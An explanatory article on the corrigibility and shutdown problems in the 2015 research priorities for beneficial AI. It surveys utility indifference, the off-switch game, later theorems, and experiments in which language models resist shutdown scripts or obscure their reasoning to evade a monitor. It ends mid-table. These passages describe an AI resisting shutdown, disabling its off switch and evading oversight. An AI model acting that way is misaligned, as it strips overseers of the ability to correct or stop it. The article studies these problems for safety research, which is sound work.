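# Long-term control problems in the 2015 research priorities for robust and beneficial AI

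## The 2015 agenda and its long-term half

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is a list of research topics that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drew up in January 2015. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford. Roughly half of their agenda covers issues that were already close in 2015, such as self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs to machines. The other half covers research that could help people keep future systems safe and correctable when those systems would surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

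The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 to identify research of this kind (FLI, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the agenda with input from attendees. FLI attached it to an open letter of the same title, which Galef announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

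The long-term half draws heavily on the work of two more organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, did mathematical research on how to build smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Dewey worked, was a research centre at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied threats to humanity's long-run future.

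### Three texts

The agenda exists in two versions and has a longer companion. The earliest version still in circulation is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", so it is a revision from some days after the letter. A footnote in it credits János Kramár and Richard Mallah with major input. The other version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), is the same agenda with some rewording. It appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main scientific society for AI research (AAAI). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) posted a free copy the following February, with a note that places the article in volume 36, number 4.

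The agenda's companion is FLI's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey repeats whole paragraphs from the agenda, but it adds numbered, often very concrete questions under each heading and appends chapters on forecasting and policy.

The survey file has no date, and the one on FLI's web page for it, 25 January 2016, is almost certainly wrong. Kumar (2016), *Grants RFP Overview*, a page for FLI's first grants competition, has the same date, although initial proposals for that competition were due on 1 March 2015. The most likely explanation is that someone re-posted a batch of old pages that day. The text of the call, in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), refers to a funding programme "announced this month", which means January 2015, and directs applicants to the survey for FLI's "most comprehensive list of example research questions".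 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added money to the competition and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, also says that FLI published a document expanding on the priorities alongside the call.

The wording also supports an early 2015 date. The survey matches the January version where the magazine version differs, for instance in how it describes the actor whose preferences a machine is to infer. Some doubt remains, because the surviving copy of the call is a re-posting that FLI could have edited, and the announcement that Hibbard (2015), in *Request for proposals*, forwarded on 6 February mentions only a "list of example topics". Still, early 2015 has much better support than 2016, and late January is a fair guess because Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, gives 22 January as the day applications opened.

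### Four headings, used twice

Russell and colleagues sort both short-term and long-term computer-science research under the same four headings. They pair three of the headings with questions an engineer might ask.

| Heading | The agenda's question | Long-term problem placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Self-modifying agents |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Value learning |
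| Security | No question; the aim is to stop unauthorised parties from manipulating the system | Containment |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Corrigibility |

The difference between verification and validity is the least obvious of these. To verify a system is to prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the system still bad, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, which meets the requirement, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch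 this kind of mistake in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

In the long-term half, the distinctive verification problem is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times, so that a proof about today's program has to carry over to programs nobody has written yet. The validity worry is that people cannwrite down what they want across every domain of life, which is the reason for value learning, where the system learns what to value from evidence. For security, engineers may have to keep outsiders from getting in and also limit what the system itself can do to the outside world, using containers that Russell and colleagues describe as useful "if the problems of validity and control are not solved". Control changes most between the two halves, from short-term problems like handing the steering of a car back to its driver to the long-term problem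 that the system may have reasons to resist the hand-over. A corrigible system does not resist its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

*AI Risk Why and How*, a set of slides by FLI co-founder Krakovna, sorts the topics the same way, listing value learning under validity, containment under security and corrigibility under control, each as an example. In the agenda's vocabulary, then, only corrigibility is a "control" problem. The phrase "the control problem" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means the whole task of ensuring that a far more capable system does what its makers intend. Value learning, containment and the other topics are control problems only in this broader sense. Dewey also used the phrase, in an essay on "the superintelligence control problem" listed in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence*.

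Ontological crises are missing from the table because the agenda never names them. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goals refer to something that its improved model of the world no longer contains. The term appears only in the survey, in the validity section's subsection on "ensuring goal stability". The same subsection includes questions about agents that must trust their own modified successors. The survey therefore covers self-modification under two headings, which suggests that the four-way sorting was a convenience that its users did not follow strictly.

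### Agents, utility and instrumental subgoals

An agent, in the agenda's definition, is a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A common way to describe what an agent is after is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve its goal better. Actions usually have uncertain results, so one takes the utility of each possible result, multiplies it by the probability of that result given the action, and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

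EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the largest sum.

Suppose a delivery robot has a utility function that gives 10 for a parcel delivered on time, 9 for a parcel delivered late and 0 for no delivery. If it sets off at once, there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off on the way, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it first disables its off switch, it will certainly arrive, but late, for an expected utility of 9. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore disable the switch, even though its utility function values only the delivery and has no term for survival or the switch. If the chance of shutdown were only 5%, setting off at once would have an expected utility of 9.5, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

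Disabling the switch is an instrumental subgoal, meaning it is worth doing only because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that certain subgoals would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected goal-seeking systems to tend to improve themselves, represent their goals as utility functions, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Giving a system a harmless-looking goal does not prevent trouble, because the trouble comes from the means the system uses to pursue it.

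Most later writers discuss the idea in the form Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He focuses on superintelligent agents, which he defines as far better than any human at working out means to ends. The long-term half of the agenda sets a lower bar of better-than-human performance in most cognitive tasks. Bostrom pairs this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goals it can have. If that is right, a system will not acquire decent goals just by becoming more intelligent, and its designers have to supply them.

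Bostrom also adds goal preservation, which bears directly on correction. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He thinks this may be more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, but a program with new goals no longer works towards the old ones. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas an agent can have good instrumental reasons to do something without feeling any urge to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

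Russell and colleagues give a short version of this argument in their discussion of control. They write that for a system that picks the actions that best complete its task, avoiding whatever would stop it from continuing is "a natural subgoal", and that it "would rationally avoid" being repurposed, deactivated or substantially altered. They treat gathering resources as another natural subgoal.

The argument shows convincingly that a system can resist shutdown without malice or a survival instinct. But it applies to a system that chooses actions by their long-run consequences, has a model of its own shutdown, and can prevent that shutdown with little enough effort to make it worthwhile. Bostrom lists cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for example to become a partner that others can trust, or because storing some rarely relevant part of a goal takes more resources than it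 is worth. The phrase "a wide range of goals" is also vague. The survey treats that vagueness as a research question: whether most final goals lead an optimiser to seize ever more space and resources, and in what sense of "most".

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has since used decision theory to test the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds some of the predicted biases, including one towards preserving present desires, but judges that they only weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe. Real systems get their goals from designers and training, so this result doesn't settle what any actual system will do. It does suggest that "almost any goal" is too strong, and that it is safer to say a capable maximiser has a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would frustrate its goal, and that someone has to design that reason away.

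### The argument for starting early

In 2015 no such system existed, so Russell and colleagues had to explain why anyone should work on the problem yet. They argue that if there is a "non-negligible" probability that AI researchers will reach human-like breadth and better-than-human performance in the foreseeable future, then some research now on keeping the result safe is worth doing. The probability need not be high, just as homeowners buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely. Estimates of the probability vary widely, but they think few people would say with great confidence that it is negligible, given the track record of such predictions. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called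 interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

The two anecdotes are weak evidence about forecasting. Rutherford's and Woolley's dismissals are famous because they were wrong, so they don't show how often confident dismissals turn out to be right. One could as easily list breakthroughs that failed to arrive on schedule, many of them from AI's early decades. But Russell and colleagues only need to show that a possibility isn't practically ruled out because a leading expert thinks it is nonsense, and two good counterexamples go a long way towards showing that. They also quote a 2008–09 AAAI panel whose members were mostly sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively, but still shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

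The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2015. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something equally bad. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, not measured frequencies, but they make it hard to call "non-negligible" a fringe view.

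The comparison with home insurance is weaker than it looks. The agenda considers the probability that AI research *succeeds*, whereas the comparison uses the probability that a house burns down. Success isn't itself a harm, so one also needs the probability that a successful system would do great harm without the extra research. The instrumental-subgoal argument gives a reason to think this probability is above zero, but doesn't give a number. Home insurance also pays out after a loss, on terms fixed in advance, whereas safety research helps only if it prevents the loss, which makes it more like installing sprinklers of an untested design.

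Written out, the research is worth its cost C if

p × h × r × L > C

where p is the probability that such AI arrives, h the probability that it then causes disaster without the research, r the fraction of that danger which the research removes, and L the size of the loss. The argument from Rutherford and the house fire concerns p and nothing else.

This affects how much to spend. If p and h are each 10% and r is only one in ten thousand, the research lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million. If the disaster is the death of everyone alive in 2015, that saves about 7,000 lives in expectation. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round, so the price would be under a thousand dollars a life. A programme a hundred times as expensive with the same effect would still be a bargain by the standards that governments apply to road safety.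 A sceptic who sets r at zero should spend nothing. The argument doesn't determine a budget between these extremes, and the agenda offers only the word "modest" in place of a figure.

In 2015 this hardly mattered in practice, because the sums involved were small. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each. Krakovna reports that FLI's competition drew around 300 applications requesting a total of $100 million, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Larger sums require a view about timing, which "the foreseeable future" does not provide. Writing for the same funder in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence: the philanthropic opportunity*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) said that he would consider the cause important even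 if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, but would then give it lower priority. He also argued that the field was highly neglected and could productively absorb far more work than was being done, a consideration absent from the insurance comparison.

The argument gives even less guidance on what to study. It supports early work only if that work can be useful before anyone knows what the eventual systems will look like. MIRI's researchers believed it could, and the summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* includes their claim that theoretical research "which can be done today" would make it easier to design aligned systems later. Open Philanthropy was less sure. It thought it was too early to be confident about which directions would matter, so it welcomed a broad range of projects. Even so, by Open Philanthropy's own account, deep learning was somewhat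 under-represented among the winners, and every leading AI system since has been based on it.

Russell and colleagues do not rank their topics, and they say that the list is not exhaustive. They are mostly cautious about each topic's prospects, writing that a line of research "could be useful" or that a question "warrants investigation". They are more hopeful about corrigibility, where they judge that both theoretical and practical work "appears tractable and useful".

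## Corrigibility: building a system that accepts correction and shutdown

The agenda covers corrigibility in one paragraph of its control section. Russell and colleagues argue that a system pursuing a task "would rationally avoid" shutdown or repurposing, and they judge work on systems that would not do this "tractable and useful". For example, they suggest it may be possible to design a utility function or decision process under which a system will not try to avoid shutdown.

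The agenda cites *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), for both the word and the example. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and Stuart Armstrong worked at FHI. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 with a short notice, *New paper*, and it appeared at an AAAI workshop in Austin in late January 2015, about three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. The abstract is less optimistic than the agenda, describing even the simplified problem in the paper as "wide-open".

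The two descriptions don't strictly conflict, since a young problem can be both tractable and wide open. But the agenda doesn't mention that the utility function Soares and colleagues analyse in most detail meets only one of their five requirements without qualification, or that they thought it possible that no simple function of that form could meet them all. Russell may have had his own reasons for optimism, since MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* lists him among its key personnel and promises both a theoretical framework and a software engineering methodology.

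### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues would rather remove an agent's incentive to resist correction than build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", which they think is unwise. They therefore reject the approach of keeping the agent's ordinary goal and adding penalties for lying, blocking the off switch and so on. An agent that expects to lose something through correction still has a reason to influence its programmers, and the penalty only leads it to look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception"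 doesn't cover.

To make the question precise they study the smallest case they can find, an expected-utility maximiser with a shutdown button. Its utility function should meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. Any subagents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
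5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a final action a₂. The programmers supply a normal utility function U_N, which is their first, possibly mistaken, attempt to state what they want, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards stopping safely.

The simplest combination scores outcomes by U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. An agent with this combined function shuts down after a press, but it also has an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If shutdown scores too low, the agent will use resources to make a press less likely. If shutdown scores too high, it will use resources to make a press more likely. Since the button exists to stop alarming behaviour, an agent that cannot reach it might do something alarming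 on purpose so that someone else presses it. The programmers could try to make the two scores exactly equal, but they would have to know in advance how well the agent can do in each case, and the balance would shift whenever the agent had good or bad luck.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) had suggested a way to keep the balance automatically in *Utility indifference*, an FHI report. He imagines an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would try to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion by ensuring that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this in its entry *Utility indifference* as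 the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem.

In the two-step model, Soares and colleagues implement the idea by adding a correction f(a₁) to the shutdown branch:

U = U_N if there is no press

U = U_S + f(a₁) if there is a press

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. In the press branch the U_S terms therefore cancel on average:

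E[U | press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

The no-press branch has the same expected value by definition. Since both branches are worth the same, their probabilities drop out:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

So the agent picks its first action as a normal maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It still shuts down after a press, because by then it has already taken a₁, so f(a₁) is a constant and doesn't affect which final action scores best under U_S.

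Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to continuing and 0 to shutdown, the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can disable the button but loses 1 unit of utility by doing so.

| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Without compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| With compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

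The uncompensated agent disables the button, while the compensated one leaves it alone only because disabling it carries a penalty of 1. Without that penalty, the compensated agent would be indifferent between the two actions, and if disabling the button brought even a small benefit, such as saving the electricity the button uses, the agent would do it.

### What the compensation breaks

This causes the failure that Soares and colleagues consider harder to fix. An agent that plans as if no one will press the button has no reason to keep it working. If mending a frayed wire to the button would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.99, the agent leaves the wire frayed.

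The same goes for whatever the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to run the heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that including code to halt the machines on command reduces normal utility by 0.1, and that machines which keep running after a shutdown score −1,000 under U_S. Because f subtracts the expected shutdown utility, a loss of 1,000 in the shutdown branch raises the compensation by 1,000, and any larger penalty would be offset in the same way. The agent expects 9.9 if it writes the halting code and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the code out.

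The compensated agent will also accept strange bets, such as one that gains 1 if there is no press and loses 1,000 if there is, because it evaluates bets as though a press were impossible. Worse, it can raise its expected utility by arranging when the button is pressed, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Their example is a coin toss worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. No press would then imply heads, so the expected utility given no press would be 10, and the agent builds the arm. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result so that its programmers will press the button. And if the programmers tend to press it after what the agent regards as good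 news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning about what would happen under a hypothetical button press, instead of conditioning on whether one occurs, might stop the agent from managing the news. One variant, described on Arbital, weights the two utility functions as if a press always had a 25% chance. An agent built this way can buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as though it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed using the probability of a press that the agent's own action produces, but in some situations no action is consistent with the probability it creates.

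A later formula of Armstrong's works better on this point. In a short note on *indifference utility functions*, he assumes that a press fails with some small probability ε, and compensates the agent with the utility it would expect if someone pressed the button *and the press failed*. In the coin example, a press that fails after tails leaves the agent with tails, which is worth 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. This works only if the failure is random and independent of the coin and anything else the agent cares about. The formula still subtracts the expected utility of the new goal, so it gives the agent no more reason to keep the button working than the earlier one did.

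Even a perfect way of combining U_N and U_S would leave the problem of writing U_S. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once may endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site could keep parts of the agent running for days. Requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else is not a simple fix either, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Soares and colleagues did not know how many resources the agent should devote to preserving this behaviour, and they wondered whether a solution would have to abandon utility maximisation.

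### Learners that ignore interruptions

One way to make progress on corrigibility is to pursue a more limited goal. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) study whether reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error from numerical rewards, will learn to prevent or seek interruptions by a human operator. They find that the answer depends on the learning rule.

Suppose an operator stops a robot whenever it goes through a certain door. If the robot uses a learning rule called Sarsa, it estimates the value of a situation from the action it actually took next. Going through the door keeps ending badly, so the robot learns to avoid the door, and thereby the operator's control. If it uses Q-learning instead, it estimates the value from the best available next action, whether or not it was able to take that action, so interruptions don't change its estimate for the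 door. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense, that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, and that even an idealised, uncomputable learner can have this property.

These are proofs about real algorithms, which the 2015 paper did not offer, but they address a much narrower question. The learners cannot modify themselves, so the question of whether an agent would preserve its own off switch never arises (Arbital). Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the approach needs a model of the world that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. A system that can read about its own operators does not meet that condition.

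### The off-switch game

Russell instead argues, in BBVA OpenMind's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, that machines should be explicitly uncertain about the true objectives of the people they are meant to help. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published the off-switch game, which shows how this uncertainty can make a machine accept shutdown without a compensation term.

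A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, u, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human permits the action exactly when u is positive, waiting has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than that of acting or switching off. For example, if u has a 60% chance of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching off has 0, and waiting has 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because the human's decision provides information about u.

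The argument holds only if the human knows what is good for them and acts on it, and the robot knows enough about what the human knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites later work on a version where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In that version, giving the human more information can make the robot less likely to wait.

MIRI's more fundamental objection predates the game. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is meant to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain what satisfies them. Its programmers assume that if something goes wrong, they can express their dissatisfaction. The agent will learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. It resists because it is uncertain only about the facts that the definition of its goal refers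 to, not about the definition itself.

In the off-switch game, waiting beats acting by E[max(−u, 0)], the average harm the robot thinks it might do, which is 4 in the example above. This advantage shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes confident that u is positive. That is fine if u really is the human's utility, but if the programmers made a mistake in telling the robot how to infer u, it can become confident of something false and lose its reason to defer to the people who could point out the mistake. Hudson similarly objects that the result requires an AI already trying to optimise a human's utility function, which is itself an open problem. The game is a good argument for building machines that are uncertain about human preferences, but they would still need an off switch that works when the uncertainty is of the wrong kind. Value learning covers how a machine might infer preferences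 from behaviour.

### Theorems about useful agents

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since generalized the shutdown problem. He drops the assumption that the agent has a utility function and asks which conditions on its preferences are enough to make it interfere with its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's central theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

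Most of the conditions are hard to give up in a useful agent. They include transitive preferences, thinking at least one step ahead, and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The most contestable condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was broad and strong enough. In two further theorems, he argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button, and that more patient agents will give up more now to control it later.

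Thorstad accepts the mathematics but thinks it proves little about catastrophe. In Thornley's set-up, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares at all about human wishes may prefer to continue when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does. Similarly, a trained dog will drop something it found on the pavement when told to, even if it would rather eat it.

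Thorstad has a similar reply to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. Kramár helped draft the agenda, and Krakovna's slides sorted its topics. Their theorem concerns an agent that faces a situation unlike any in its training and can either shut down or move to states that it can keep revisiting. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a revisitable state will make a sufficiently patient agent avoid shutdown. If training makes all the reward functions that fit the training data equally likely, shutdown becomes improbable as the number of revisitable states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because modern systems do carry lessons from familiar cases over to similar new ones.

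He is right that both theorems need extra premises to support any conclusion about extinction. But his own argument assumes that the agent has learned to give some weight to human wishes. That is reasonable to expect of today's language models, but the 2015 work was meant to provide a safeguard for when such learning has gone wrong.

Thornley's theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about whether the button is pressed, so he proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories *of the same length*. Such an agent would rather collect five coins than three in a short life, and likewise in a long one, but has no preference between a short life and a long one. This differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever paid a pound more, while someone who cannot rank them might not. A lack of preference that persists despite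 such small bonuses leaves the agent with no reason to give up coins for a longer life.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button lengthens the game. They rewarded the agents for choosing randomly between lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible given the length, and the agents came close to the best possible score on both. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way give up coins they could have collected. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the trained agent does so about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Hudson objects that because the agent compares only histories of equal length, it can plan for a tiny chance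 of surviving a shutdown command as though survival were guaranteed.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go to the opposite extreme and propose an AI whose *only* final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would let it reach that goal by completing useful work. If it ever became able to escape their control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would be much less harmful than most failures. As Soares and colleagues pointed out, however, an agent that wants its shutdown button pressed may threaten people to make them press it. Goldstein and Robinson think designers can avoid this, for instance by making shutdown easier to obtain in other ways than through blackmail. That seems plausible for a single machine in a controlled setting, but less so for one that would rather not meet its designers' conditions.

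### Limited goals and short horizons

The agenda's discussion of resource acquisition mentions two further ways to weaken an agent's motive for gaining control. One is to discount the future steeply. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 per step, its operators will press the shutdown button in ten steps, and disabling the button means giving up 1 unit of reward now. The agent disables the button if γ = 0.99, because the rewards it would lose after the press are worth about 904 now, but leaves it alone if γ = 0.5, because they are then worth about 0.02.

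The same agent won't pursue any project that takes ten steps to produce a reward. Thornley later proved this trade-off in general form, and it limits what discounting alone can achieve. The companion survey nevertheless lists steep discounting as a possible way to control an untrusted general AI.

The other idea comes from Bostrom, who calls goals "domestic" if they demand only actions whose consequences are limited in scope. An agent with a domestic goal should seek fewer resources, but it would still have a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes. As Russell put it in a remark quoted by Hudson, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Limited consequences are also hard to define formally. One later attempt, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of unrelated auxiliary goals and penalises it for any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Seizing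 a power station would greatly change what it could achieve, unlike making coffee.

Nayebi builds this penalty into a larger design. He starts with an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. He assumes that shutting down gives zero reward for ever, that tampering with the reward signal gives more than twice the normal maximum for ever, and that some catastrophic states have positive reward because the designers got the reward wrong. Under these assumptions, no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across all such environments. This isn't very surprising, since the assumptions make shutdown about the least attractive thing the agent can do.

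Nayebi's alternative has five separate utilities, in descending order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch reachable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. He proves that the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait for the human, and he extends the guarantee, with error bounds, to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. The five utilities still add up to one number, so the guarantee depends on their content, above all on a term that directly rewards the agent for waiting.

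These utilities are hard to learn accurately enough. The one-round bound requires the learned total to be within a small error of the true total on *every possible history*. Machine learning seldom achieves that in unfamiliar situations, where corrigibility matters most. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has modified will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

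Hudson has a neater solution to the problem of short horizons. His agent cares only about its immediate reward, but that reward is a prediction of long-run success. The construction has three parts:

1. The agent gets the option to refuse any update or shutdown at no cost. It then has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one.
2. For each action, its reward is what the original goal would expect to gain if the agent took that action *and refused*.
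3. It gets a small bonus δ for accepting.

In Hudson's example, a robot heading for a target passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. With the numbers from the earlier example, taking the direct route and refusing shutdown is worth 10, detouring to press the button is worth 9, and taking the direct route and accepting shutdown is worth 5. After the transformation, taking the direct route and accepting shutdown is worth 10 + δ, more than any other option, so the robot takes the direct route and stops when asked.

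Hudson's proposal is a form of utility indifference with a better baseline. The 2015 version gives the agent the utility it would expect if the shutdown button were not pressed, which gives it a reason to influence when the button is pressed. Hudson's version gives it the utility it would expect if it ignored the press, so a press doesn't make up for bad luck and the agent gains nothing by influencing when one comes. He claims that the basic construction meets four of the five requirements, and he adds an extension to cover successors. In grid worlds, agents given standard training avoided correction, while agents trained on the transformed goal did not. With language models, he only described the transformed goal in the prompt, and this sharply reduced how often they obscured their written reasoning to escape a monitor that could shut them down.

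This proposal comes closest so far to what Soares and colleagues asked for, but it assumes a lot. The agent must predict accurately how well it would do if it refused, and must really not care about later rewards. Interfering with the update channel must always make the agent worse off, or it has no reason to leave the channel alone. Developers would also have to build in a working option to refuse, which is worrying in a system whose training may have failed. Until someone corrects it, the agent pursues the original goal as hard as ever, so its operators need some other way of noticing that the goal is wrong.

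### Shutdown tests on deployed models

When the agenda appeared, no system could understand that someone was about to switch it off. Researchers can now test the prediction directly, at least on language model agents.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Three of the most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

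Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the strengthened instructions also told them to comply by continuing to request the next problem. However, *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, made models more likely to resist.

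Much of this looks like confusion about which of two instructions takes priority, and it is poor evidence of a drive to survive. But the agenda's argument applies to any system that prioritizes its task over being shut down, and the models did roughly that by default.

A larger test from October 2026 separates unwillingness to stop from doubt about who is asking. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted a shutdown request at ten points in recordings of agents at work. They used six wordings, from a plain "stop now" to a warning about the token budget, and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: two programming benchmarks and a set of real developers' conversations. With seven models, this came to 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

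Refusing, postponing or carrying on with the work all counted as non-compliance. Across all seven models, the non-compliance rate was 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, 1.4% on the developers' conversations and 0.8% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version without signatures, and another in which they hid a fake shutdown request, which the agent should ignore, in a file or query result that it read during its work.

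| Model | Did not stop, signature check available (%) | Did not stop, no signature check (%) | Stopped for a planted fake (of 32) |
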